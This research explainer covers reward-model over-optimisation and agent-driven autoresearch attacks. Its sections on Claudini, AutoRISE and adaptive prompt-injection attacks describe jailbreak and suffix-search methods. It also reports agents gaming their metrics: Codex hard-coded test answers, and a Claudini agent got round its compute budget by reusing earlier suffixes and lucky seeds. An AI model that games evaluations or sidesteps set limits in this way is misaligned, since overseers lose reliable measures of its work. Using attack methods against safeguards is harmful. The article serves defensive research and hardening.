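# Using automated research agents to find attacks on reward models, and hardening reward models against them

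## Reward models and what counts as an attack on one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. When developers use one to train a large language model, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because the reward model learns from human judgements. It became widely known through the release of ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", the longer process that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

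A reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly. A language model trained hard enough on the reward model's scores tends to find its errors and earn high scores with poor answers, which is called reward hacking. Developers could search for these errors and repair them first, which is known as hardening. Since March 2026, they have been able to do this search with software agents built on frontier language models, which can run long series of experiments unattended. Some of these agents have already discovered attacks on language models. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an example of such agents running a full research loop against a learned reward model, so the argument for doing it rests on related experiments.

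### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The model is usually a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number for each response. Its parameters are adjusted to make the number higher for the response the annotator preferred.

The usual bridge between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of an annotator preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

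P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82.

Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

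L = −E[log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))]

where x is the prompt, y_w the response the annotator preferred, y_l the one the annotator rejected, and E the average over the dataset. For the pair above, the loss is about 0.20 if the annotator chose A. If the annotator chose B it is about 1.70, and the training step pushes the two scores towards each other.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result, so a score of 3.0 means little without the scores of other responses for comparison. The formula also constrains the scores only through the pairs that annotators compared, so the score of a response unlike anything in the dataset is an extrapolation.

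### Training a policy on the score

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model under training is the policy: a rule that produces a response to each prompt. The standard objective for the policy is

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, equal to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by the constant β. To compute the KL, we divide each response's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over many responses written by the trained policy. Identical models have a KL of 0. At a KL of 1 the typical ratio is about 2.7, and at a KL of 8 it is about 3,000.

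Developers penalise the policy for drifting because the reward model's scores are most reliable on responses like those it learned from, and training moves the policy away from them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting error "decision-dependent" because optimisation changes which responses the policy produces, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

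Suppose β is 0.1. An honest policy, one that has learned to write somewhat better answers, averages a reward of 2.0 at a KL of 1. Its objective is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. A second policy has found a pattern that the reward model overrates, and averages 3.0 at a KL of 8. Its objective is 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2. Training favours the second policy even if its answers are poor, because the objective measures quality only through the reward model. Any β above one seventh, about 0.14, would reverse the result. But a higher β also penalises honest improvements more, and we can calculate the right value here only because the example states which policy is honest.

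A pattern of this kind can start out very rare. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case with three possible outputs, two common ones at 49% each and a third at 2%. The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks informative on ordinary samples. But it gives the highest reward to the rare output, which is the worst of the three. The policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales, so a reward lead of about 3.2β, or 0.32 at β = 0.1, is enough to make the rare output as likely as a common one.

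### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. Its scores served as the gold reward, meaning the judgement that a reward model is meant to imitate. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller "proxy" reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on most of those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. They could measure both the proxy score and the gold score at every point in the optimisation.

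They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Under both, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy's score went on climbing. The stretch after the peak is over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL, the gold curves fitted two short formulas:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

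reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Roughly, a is the rate of early improvement and b is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d, so the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value by d = a/b. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n to get the same effect.

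When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run early would have. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, the penalty keeps a policy away from the reward model's errors but doesn't fix them, so hardening requires changing the reward model itself.

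They also worked out the effect of random error alone. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing by the proxy would yield less gold reward than the proxy scores indicated, but more optimisation would always increase the gold reward. Because the measured gold reward fell instead, either the noise was not well-behaved or the errors were systematically concentrated in the responses that optimisation favours.

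All of that work used GPT-3-era models. Evidence from 2026 indicates that current reward models still behave this way, with some qualifications about the size of the effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, rebuilt the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy recorded the highest gold reward reachable by best-of-n with n up to 8,192, a KL of about 8. This peak grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% when M increases five hundredfold. In their theoretical model, the optimal KL grows only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and exceeding it risks over-optimisation. Collecting more preference pairs of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to improve robustness. Their measurements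 cover the height of the peak but don't show how far gold reward falls after it with current models.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) documents a fall in the gold score. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, with GPT-4o mini marking each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps they tested the policy on a separate medical benchmark, graded by both the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which provided the gold score. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions the gold score dropped from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The stronger judge makes mistakes too, but a fixed bias would shift all its scores up or down, so it could not explain why they fell while the training judge's scores rose. GPT-4o mini is a small, old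 judge by 2026 standards. Yang and colleagues chose it because the stronger judge costs twenty times as much, which is also why practitioners choose it, and their result does not show how long the gold score would have kept rising with a better training judge.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation in RLHF, in selection among finished responses, and in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It also reports that reward models that write out their reasoning before grading do better on validation tests than those that grade directly, but that this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a policy trains against them. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a weak guide to how well a reward model will hold up in training.

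The rise and fall is common but not guaranteed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n sampling against it does no harm. The damage depends on where the errors are. This is encouraging for hardening, because a reward model can keep many of its errors as long as optimisation does not lead to them.

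### Four sources of reward

People use "reward model" loosely for four different sources of reward. The model described so far is a scalar reward model, which reads a whole response and returns one number. A process reward model grades each step of a chain of reasoning, so a policy can earn credit for sound steps and lose it for a bad step even if the final answer is right. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade responses, often against a rubric. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the judge marked as satisfied. A programmatic verifier, such as a test suite for code, checks whether a submission has completed the task. Lambert calls training on a verifier's output "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and treats it as a separate stage from preference training.

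These types of reward model fail in different places. A scalar model learns accidental regularities in its preference data. A process model has the same weakness at every step, which gives a policy more chances to exploit it. A judge's weak point is often its rubric. Yang and colleagues describe a stock criterion such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, regardless of what follows. A verifier is exact about what it checks but measures nothing else, so code that passes the tests by a trick earns full reward.

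The attacker's access also depends on the type of reward model. Anyone who has a scalar or process model's weights (white-box access) can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the score. Judges are often available only through a commercial interface that returns just their outputs (black-box access). An ordinary test suite has no gradients, but someone who can read its code can look directly for gaps in what it checks, and its owner can close them by editing the code, without retraining.

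### What counts as an attack

An attack on a chatbot usually aims to make it write something forbidden. A reward model writes nothing of the kind, and the attacker's goal is a misplaced score. Bukharin and colleagues define success on a pair of responses. For a prompt x, the attack must produce y₁ and y₂ such that

R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂) while R_gold(x, y₁) < R_gold(x, y₂)

In words, the reward model gives a higher score to the response that is actually worse. A high score alone doesn't show that an attack succeeded, because the response may deserve it. If a bad response gets a low score, the reward model is working correctly.

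The second half is harder to check because nobody can measure the gold reward directly in a real setting. Experimenters approximate it with a designated larger reward model, a strong language model or human raters, and errors in that approximation affect any attack success rate (the share of test cases on which the attack works). The definition is also broad, since every imperfect reward model ranks some pairs in the wrong order. Bukharin and colleagues found that two similar responses could meet the condition by chance, so they added a stricter statistical threshold in their synthetic tests.

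Even a pair that passes may be any of three things, which matter to very different degrees in training.

An attack on a reward model may be a single odd input. Bukharin and colleagues found that some well-regarded reward models give high scores to responses with random text in the middle. If such a response works on only one prompt, and the starting model would almost never write it, training may never produce it.

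It may be an instance of a general bias, a tendency that shows up on average across many prompts. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a note of doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy in picking it dropped by an average of 22.6%. They also found biases related to length, answer order, flattery of the user and the writing style of particular language models. Several of the newer reward models penalised long answers, apparently because their makers had worked to remove the older preference for them. A bias like this is a defect, but its effect on a policy depends on how strong it is relative to everything else that affects the score.

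An attack may also be a strategy that a policy can learn, one that earns high reward on most prompts and that training can reach by small steps from the starting model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) records a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began apologising persistently, its rewards inflated, and the training run collapsed. The reward model's bias led to a strategy because an apology is easy to add to almost any response. A policy that has learned to exploit the system it faces in this way is called an adversarial policy, a term borrowed from research on two-player games, whether somebody trained it for the purpose or it arose as a by-product.

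Hardening is mostly about learnable strategies. A search could find thousands of odd inputs, and a retrained reward model could score them all correctly, but the gold reward could still start to fall at the same training step. So a count of successful attacks isn't very informative unless we know which kind they are.

### The autoresearch loop

Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to find their attacks. An agent that does research could search more widely because it can invent and test search methods. The template for this approach is *autoresearch*, a small software project that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. It gives an AI agent a working set-up for training a small language model on one graphics processor and leaves the agent to improve it overnight.

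The agent may edit only the training script, but it can change anything in it, including the model's architecture, optimiser and batch size. A second file, which stays fixed, holds the data preparation and evaluation code. A third, which the human edits, gives the agent instructions in plain language. Every experiment trains for exactly five minutes and is scored by the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training, where lower is better. The agent changes the script, runs it, keeps the change if the score improved and discards it if not, then starts again, completing about twelve experiments an hour. In general, an autoresearch loop is any cycle in which an agent proposes a method, writes it as code, runs it under a fixed budget, reads the score and tries again without a human involved in each step.

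*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Karpathy's own trial, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Critics replied that automated machine learning had worked this way for years. Karpathy answered that the older systems were far weaker, whereas his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments. He also claimed that agents could do the same for "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Attack success is one such metric, and the Claudini project soon used agents to write attack algorithms against language models.

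An agent can game a metric even when it cannot edit the evaluation code. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, a read-only metric and three runs each to identify which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy speech transcript. Codex reached error scores about ten times lower than Claude Code's, largely by writing the answers to individual test items into its program. It hard-coded 19 to 41 verse numbers per run, while Claude Code hard-coded none. In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out test set, told the agents about it, hid the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. The hard-coding stopped, but because they made all four changes at once, they cannot say which one stopped it. Codex's underlying method was then better than Claude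 Code's at finding and splitting verses in the held-out data, so an agent that games a metric may also be doing good work.

An autoresearch loop optimises a proxy. A loop that attacks a reward model would have two proxies, the reward model and the metric that counts successful exploits, and the agent should exploit only the first. The metric combines the reward model's score with the gold reward. The score takes little compute, because it needs only one pass through the reward model. The gold reward is harder to obtain, because it requires a judgement that stays reliable over hundreds of experiments while an agent looks for ways around it.

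## Claudini: agents that write attack algorithms

An attack on a language model is easier to score than an attack on a reward model, because a program can check whether the model produced a chosen output without anyone judging its quality. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) used this kind of check to run autoresearch loops in which agents invented new attack algorithms. They published the paper in March 2026, and the figures here come from a later revision that changed them. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Claude Code.

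The agent writes a program that searches for the attack text. In many earlier automated attacks, a language model wrote a persuasive request itself, read the refusal and tried again. A program can run on a new prompt or a new model without the agent, so any improvement to it carries over to later attacks.

### The token-forcing loss

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The attacks in Claudini add a short sequence of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a prompt. The attacker chooses a target output in advance and searches for a suffix that makes the model produce it. The token-forcing loss measures how close a suffix comes:

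L(x) = −Σ log p(t_i | prompt, x, t_1 … t_(i−1))

Here x is the suffix, t_i is the i-th token of the target, and p is the probability that the model gives this token after reading the prompt, the suffix and the earlier target tokens. Suppose the target has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 with one suffix. The loss is 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0. A suffix that raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8 lowers the loss to about 0.33. At a loss of zero, the model is certain to produce the target.

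The attacker has white-box access, but the search is still hard because tokens are discrete. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^75 possible suffixes of 15 tokens, and no suffix lies halfway between two others. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). At each step, GCG computes the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix to estimate roughly how much each possible replacement token would lower the loss. By default, it keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, draws 512 random single-token replacements from them, computes the true loss of each and adopts the best. GCG can stall when no single replacement lowers the loss, even if changing two tokens together would.

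Panfilov and colleagues implemented 33 methods related to GCG, published between 2019 and 2026, as baselines and as a library for the agent to build on. Many replace one or a few tokens at a time, as GCG does. Others use a continuous relaxation, which treats each position as an adjustable blend of tokens and gradually pushes the blend towards a single token. A few use no gradients at all.

To make the methods comparable, Panfilov and colleagues removed most of the parts designed for jailbreaking, such as a judge that scores how harmful the output is. They warn that a method that ranks low in their tests may do better in its original use.

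### How the loop runs

In each iteration, the agent reads the existing methods and their results, writes a new algorithm as a Python class, submits a job to test it on GPUs, and inspects the outcome before deciding what to try next. Every new method goes into the library with its score, which is the average loss on a fixed set of training targets. The agent also keeps a log of what it tried and what it plans to try.

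Every method runs with the same suffix length and the same compute budget, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The budget prevents a method from winning just by searching longer. The agent's instructions forbid it to change these settings, but it may read and think without limit between experiments.

Afterwards the researchers run the methods on targets the agent never had access to, and in some experiments on models it never worked with, and rank the methods on a leaderboard. They base their conclusions on these held-out results, whereas the agent sees only the training loss.

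Each run used only five A100 GPUs for the search and an ordinary commercial subscription for the agent. The subscription cost $200 for Claude Code, $100 for OpenAI's Codex and $20 for OpenCode, which ran Kimi K2.6.

### Breaking a safeguard model

The target of the first experiment was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that developers use as a filter. It reads a safety policy and a message, reasons about them, and classifies the message as safe or unsafe. It is more like a reward model than any other target in Claudini, because it judges text and the attacker wants it to judge wrongly.

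Panfilov and colleagues chose a target output in which the safeguard skips its reasoning and declares the message safe. The suffix had 30 tokens and followed a harmful query about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The agent developed its algorithms on a single query, with a budget of 10^15 FLOPs so that each experiment finished quickly. The researchers then tested the algorithms on 40 held-out queries with 300 times the budget. The algorithms searched for a new suffix for each query, so the test measured whether an algorithm generalises, not whether one suffix works on every query.

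They ran the whole loop twice, and the second agent had no access to the first agent's work. The best algorithm from one run succeeded on 75% of the held-out queries, and the best from the other succeeded on 80%. I-GCG, an improved form of GCG and the strongest of the 33 earlier methods, succeeded on 48%.

| Method | Test success | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, run 2 (version 100) | 80% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
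| Agent, run 1 (version 53) | 75% | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| I-GCG | 48% | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| MAC | 40% | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| TAO | 30% | 0.01 | 1.23 |

On 40 queries, 80% against 48% means 32 successes against 19, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the gap is less certain, because Panfilov and colleagues reported the version from each run with the highest success rate on the held-out queries, and the best of many versions usually owes some of its score to luck. I-GCG benefits from the same kind of selection, as the best of 33 earlier methods. However, the paper describes no search for better settings for the earlier methods in this experiment, whereas the agent spent many of its iterations tuning settings.

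In the table, the earlier methods have lower training losses than the agents' versions but much higher test losses. Someone choosing among these five by training loss would have picked TAO, the least successful on the test.

Panfilov and colleagues don't explain this. The most likely reason is that the training loss comes from a single query, and a search that begins with a random suffix can do very well on one query and get stuck on the next. The training column would then show only the good result. I-GCG's figures are consistent with this. If its successes on the test had losses of about 0.02, as on the training query, its failures must have averaged about 1.7 to give an overall mean of 0.91. The agents' versions do slightly worse than I-GCG on the training query but almost as well on the other queries as on that one, which is what we would expect from algorithms that get stuck less often.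 Selection probably adds to the effect, because versions chosen for their test results will tend to look good on the test relative to training.

The two agents arrived at very different designs, but both winning algorithms have features that could keep a search from getting stuck. The agent in run 1 combined two earlier methods, MAC and TAO. It used MAC's running average of past gradients, which smooths out noise, and TAO's filtering of candidate tokens by the direction in which they would move the suffix. It also added its own schedule, in which the search changes two tokens at a time for the first 80% of the steps and one at a time after that.

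The agent in run 2 kept GCG as the core of its algorithm. At each step, the algorithm takes the seven best single-token replacements, applies them together in growing combinations, and keeps the result with the lowest loss. At regular intervals, it also changes a few tokens of the best suffix at random and restarts the search from there, an old optimisation technique called iterated local search.

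### Random targets and a defended model

An algorithm developed against one model might exploit quirks of that model or of the target output. The second experiment was meant to rule this out. The agent had to make the model output sequences of ten randomly drawn tokens, using a prompt that contained only a fifteen-token suffix. A random sequence has no meaning or pattern to exploit, so lowering the loss should require better optimisation. However, the suffix is longer than the target, so it can contain the target and an instruction to repeat it. Of all the agents Panfilov and colleagues tried, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found this shortcut.

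The main run had 100 experiments. The agent worked autonomously on each target model, but Panfilov and colleagues switched it to the next one when progress levelled off. They moved it from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B after 19 experiments and to Gemma-7B after 63.

Claudini compares the agent with Optuna, a program that tunes numerical settings by using past results to choose which settings to try next. Optuna got 100 trials on each of the 25 best earlier methods, and its lowest loss on Qwen was 1.41. The agent beat that by its sixth experiment, and its 82nd version had a loss of about a tenth of that. Optuna's training losses also kept falling after its losses on held-out targets had stopped improving, while the agent's gains carried over to held-out targets. The comparison favours the agent in one respect, since Optuna could only change the numbers in an algorithm and the agent could rewrite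 the algorithm. This difference supports Karpathy's reply to his critics that agents differ from older automated machine learning because they write arbitrary code.

On held-out targets the agent's advantage was large on some models and absent on others:

| Model | Best earlier method, tuned or not | Version 53 | Version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 4.17 | 4.49 |
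| Gemma-7B | 2.44 | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (not used in the search) | 0.27 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B (not used in the search) | 2.01 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Lowest five-model average of one method | 2.51 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

These losses appear to be averages per target token. If so, a loss of 2.24 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.11, and a loss of 0.27 to about 0.76.

Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the agent's methods consistently outperform the earlier ones, which is true of the averages. On Llama-2-7B, however, version 82 did worse than the original GCG (4.15), even though the agent had run 44 experiments on that model. The table somewhat understates the agent's advantage, because the best earlier method differs on almost every row and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which to use. The result on Llama-3-8B, which the agent never worked with, is the clearest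 sign that the improvement extends beyond the training models.

Panfilov and colleagues then tested these algorithms on a harder target, Meta-SecAlign-70B. This is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that its developers adversarially trained to resist prompt injection, an attack in which text inside a document or email diverts a model from what the user asked for. In each of 50 held-out tasks, the injected text combined a plain handwritten instruction with an optimised suffix, and the attack succeeded if the model produced a fixed word instead of doing the task. Version 82 succeeded on all 50 tasks, while the best earlier method, tuned with Optuna, succeeded on 41.

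The algorithm transferred even though the agent that wrote it had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. But the algorithm had to construct new suffixes using Meta-SecAlign's own gradients, so the result doesn't show that someone without the weights could carry out the attack.

Two more limits appear in the paper's appendices. The search and the test worked directly on token numbers, and some of the suffixes would split into different tokens if they were written out as text and read back by a model, so an attacker who can send only text might succeed on fewer than 50. The researchers also ran the 70-billion-parameter model with its weights rounded to four bits, so the 100% strictly applies to that compressed copy.

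Other models could do this work too. Panfilov and colleagues also ran the random-target loop with GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, and Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.6 did best. Those two independently arrived at the same algorithm, which combines ADC, a continuous relaxation, with a gradient-rescaling method from I-GCG. Their versions differ only in a few numerical settings. The researchers suspect that this algorithm is a local optimum, meaning that small changes don't improve it even if a better algorithm exists elsewhere. The agents may also have converged partly because they started with the same library and scores.

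### Where the improvements came from

To find out how much the agents depended on earlier human work, Panfilov and colleagues repeated the random-target search on Qwen, starting the agents with only GCG instead of the full library. The agents still had internet access, but nobody suggested that they look for other methods. Opus 4.6's best training loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. GPT-5.5's was 6.03, compared with 1.06.

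Without the library, Opus 4.6 did worse than Optuna had by tuning methods invented by people. Its progress came partly from finding one of the missing methods online. This method, probe sampling, uses a small model to screen candidates with little compute, and Opus downloaded a small model to run it. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings and made little progress.

The history of the algorithms also shows this dependence. In the first safeguard run, the agent first tried several earlier methods on the training query, which had losses between about 4.2 and 5.3. (These losses are far higher than the training losses reported earlier, presumably because the search budget was much smaller.) Merging MAC and TAO and tuning the result produced most of the improvement, bringing the loss down to 1.84. Gradually reducing the randomness in how the algorithm picks candidates, followed by 26 rounds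 of tuning, brought it to 1.19. No later version in the published list did better without cheating.

Panfilov and colleagues found that original ideas were rare across their runs, and that most of them were ways of escaping a dead end in the search. Whether these ideas succeeded also depended on luck. The agent in the first safeguard run tried iterated local search, got a loss of 2.13 and moved on, while in the second run the same idea became part of the best algorithm.

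The researchers partly blame their set-up for the lack of novelty. The agent could learn only by running a complete attack and reading the final score, whereas a human researcher would stop halfway, see what was going wrong and test a small part of an idea. They therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what research agents can do. This is plausible, but they didn't test a set-up that let the agent work in smaller steps.

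In an earlier benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked agents to break published defences for image classifiers. They found that giving an agent the paper that had already broken a defence didn't significantly improve its success. The agents in Claudini, by contrast, gained a great deal from earlier work. They were newer models, and they received that work as running code with scores attached, which is easier to build on than a paper. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

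### How the agent gamed the score

In the first safeguard run, the agent eventually found ways to lower the training loss without improving the algorithm. Each search starts from a random suffix generated from a number called a seed, and some suffixes happen to lead to a lower loss than others. The agent tried many seeds, wrote one that worked well into its code, and produced 41 tuned variants around it. The loss fell from 1.19 to 0.60.

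Its next trick was more effective. It started each search from the finished suffix of the previous version. The agent produced another 49 variants this way and reached a loss of 0.028. The instructions had told it not to change the compute budget. It left the budget unchanged but got around it by carrying results from one run into the next, so each version benefited from the compute spent on earlier ones.

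These variants make up almost half of the 189 versions in the published record of the run, though the paper elsewhere gives the length of each safeguard run as 100 iterations. The variants resemble the hard-coding that Askarbekuly and colleagues observed in Codex. In both cases, the agent was supposed to produce a general method but instead stored something that worked only on the training items.

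The held-out test made these tricks easy to discount, because a suffix saved from the training query doesn't solve a different query, and a seed that was lucky once is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. Panfilov and colleagues labelled the versions that had gamed the score and left them out when they chose the best algorithm from each run. They also designed the loop so that a person could intervene if the agent started gaming the score or got stuck. This matters because the held-out test protected the conclusions but didn't stop the agent from using half of a run on worthless versions, as the 90 variants show.

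A held-out test also doesn't protect against flaws in the scoring code, which an agent can exploit on new targets as well as old ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models and checked every successful attack by hand to make sure that none had exploited the scoring. This risk is small in Claudini, because the score depends on whether the model produced particular tokens. It would be larger in a loop whose score depended on somebody's judgement of quality.

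### Autoresearch as a minimum bar

Panfilov and colleagues argue from their results that every new defence should, at minimum, have to withstand an attack by autoresearch. If a defence can't, they say, claims that it is robust aren't credible.

The argument builds on a long-standing principle in computer security that a defence should be tested against attackers who know how it works and have plenty of resources. The developers of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues studied had typically neglected this, testing against a fixed list of known attacks or against a standard algorithm such as GCG without adapting it. They had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used more compute, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

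Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, use instructions to keep a model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search, in which a language model proposed changes to the most promising attacks, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Many of the successful attacks presented the malicious task as a step the model had to complete before the user's request, so emphasising the request didn't help.

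Adaptive attacks take time and skill, which is one reason developers skip them. Autoresearch reduces that effort, and most groups that publish defences can afford the few graphics processors and the subscription it requires. If an agent breaks a defence in a few days, the defence has failed regardless of how strong the agent was. The proposed minimum bar is therefore well supported as a test for ruling out weak defences.

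A defence's survival under autoresearch is much weaker evidence than its failure. The agents' success depended heavily on the library, so a defence against a kind of attack with few published methods could survive because the agent had little to recombine. Success also depended on the model. With the same library, GPT-5.5's best loss on the random targets was almost nine times that of Opus 4.6, so a developer who tested only with GPT-5.5 might have thought the defence was much stronger. A report that a defence survived autoresearch would mean little without details of the agent, the library, the budget and the number of runs.

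An adaptive attack takes account of the defence it is meant to defeat. Claudini's safeguard experiment arguably qualifies, because the agent developed its algorithms against the safeguard model itself. The attack on Meta-SecAlign has a more impressive success rate but wasn't adaptive, because the agent developed that algorithm on undefended models and knew nothing about the defence. The result shows that the standard attacks were too weak, but it isn't evidence that an agent can study a defence and work out how to get past it.

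Another reason for caution is that the best algorithms in Claudini all use gradients, and Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable. By their count, GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens. They recommend attacks that work directly on text, through reinforcement learning, search or human ingenuity. Their own gradient-based attack did succeed 96% of the time against one defence, and Claudini suggests that better algorithms can make such attacks more dependable. But human attackers were the most dependable. Nasr and colleagues' online competition had more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario. A defence that blocks every unreadable suffix an optimiser finds could still fail against a plausible story written by a person.

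Claudini also tested its agent under unusually convenient conditions. Panfilov and colleagues gave the agent 33 methods in a common format and a script that scored any new one automatically. Someone who wants to test a new defence usually starts with unfamiliar and poorly documented code. *AutoAdvExBench*, which tests agents on 51 defences from real research projects and 24 that teachers rewrote to be easy to analyse, indicates how much this can matter. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the research code. The agent that did best on the research code broke 21% of it and 54% of the teaching versions. These scores date from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to the ability of current agents. Even so, an agent that does well in a prepared environment may not be able to prepare one itself.

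## AutoRISE and Agent Hacks Agents: what a search should keep

Claudini's agents produced a library of attack algorithms, which is useful for attacking another model. Someone repairing the attacked model also needs to know why the attacks work. Two other autoresearch loops from 2026 attack language models without needing access to their weights, and they differ in what they keep. In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), an agent improves a single attack program and keeps each change only if it raises a score. Agent Hacks Agents, a later system, keeps explanations of why attacks succeed and tests each one repeatedly before relying on it.

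### AutoRISE: one program and one score

AutoRISE searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Its agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, starts with a Python program that combines nine known techniques and chooses which models and types of harm to target. As in Claudini, the agent edits code instead of individual prompts, and it may rewrite any part of the program.

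The agent can't edit the evaluation harness, the code that runs the attack program and scores the results. In each cycle, the harness runs the program for five minutes and sends the target models' responses to three judges: GPT-5.2, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. An attack succeeds if at least two judges label the response harmful. The judges come from different companies, which makes them less likely to make the same errors.

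Gautam and colleagues first gave their judges a rubric from an existing benchmark, but the judges often marked a response as harmful just because it discussed a dangerous topic. The researchers rewrote the rubric so that a response counted as harmful only if it would help someone do harm, and compared both versions with human labels on 1,100 examples. Precision, the share of responses marked harmful that humans also considered harmful, rose from 66.5% to 91.3%. Recall, the share of harmful responses that the judges caught, fell from 90.6% to 86.0%. The gain in precision was worth the loss in recall, because an agent searching under the first rubric could have raised its score by collecting harmless responses that the judges counted as successes. But the examples came from existing datasets, so precision could be lower on attacks that the agent has optimised against these judges.

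The score combines success with variety:

score = 0.6 · success rate + 0.1 · (diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage)

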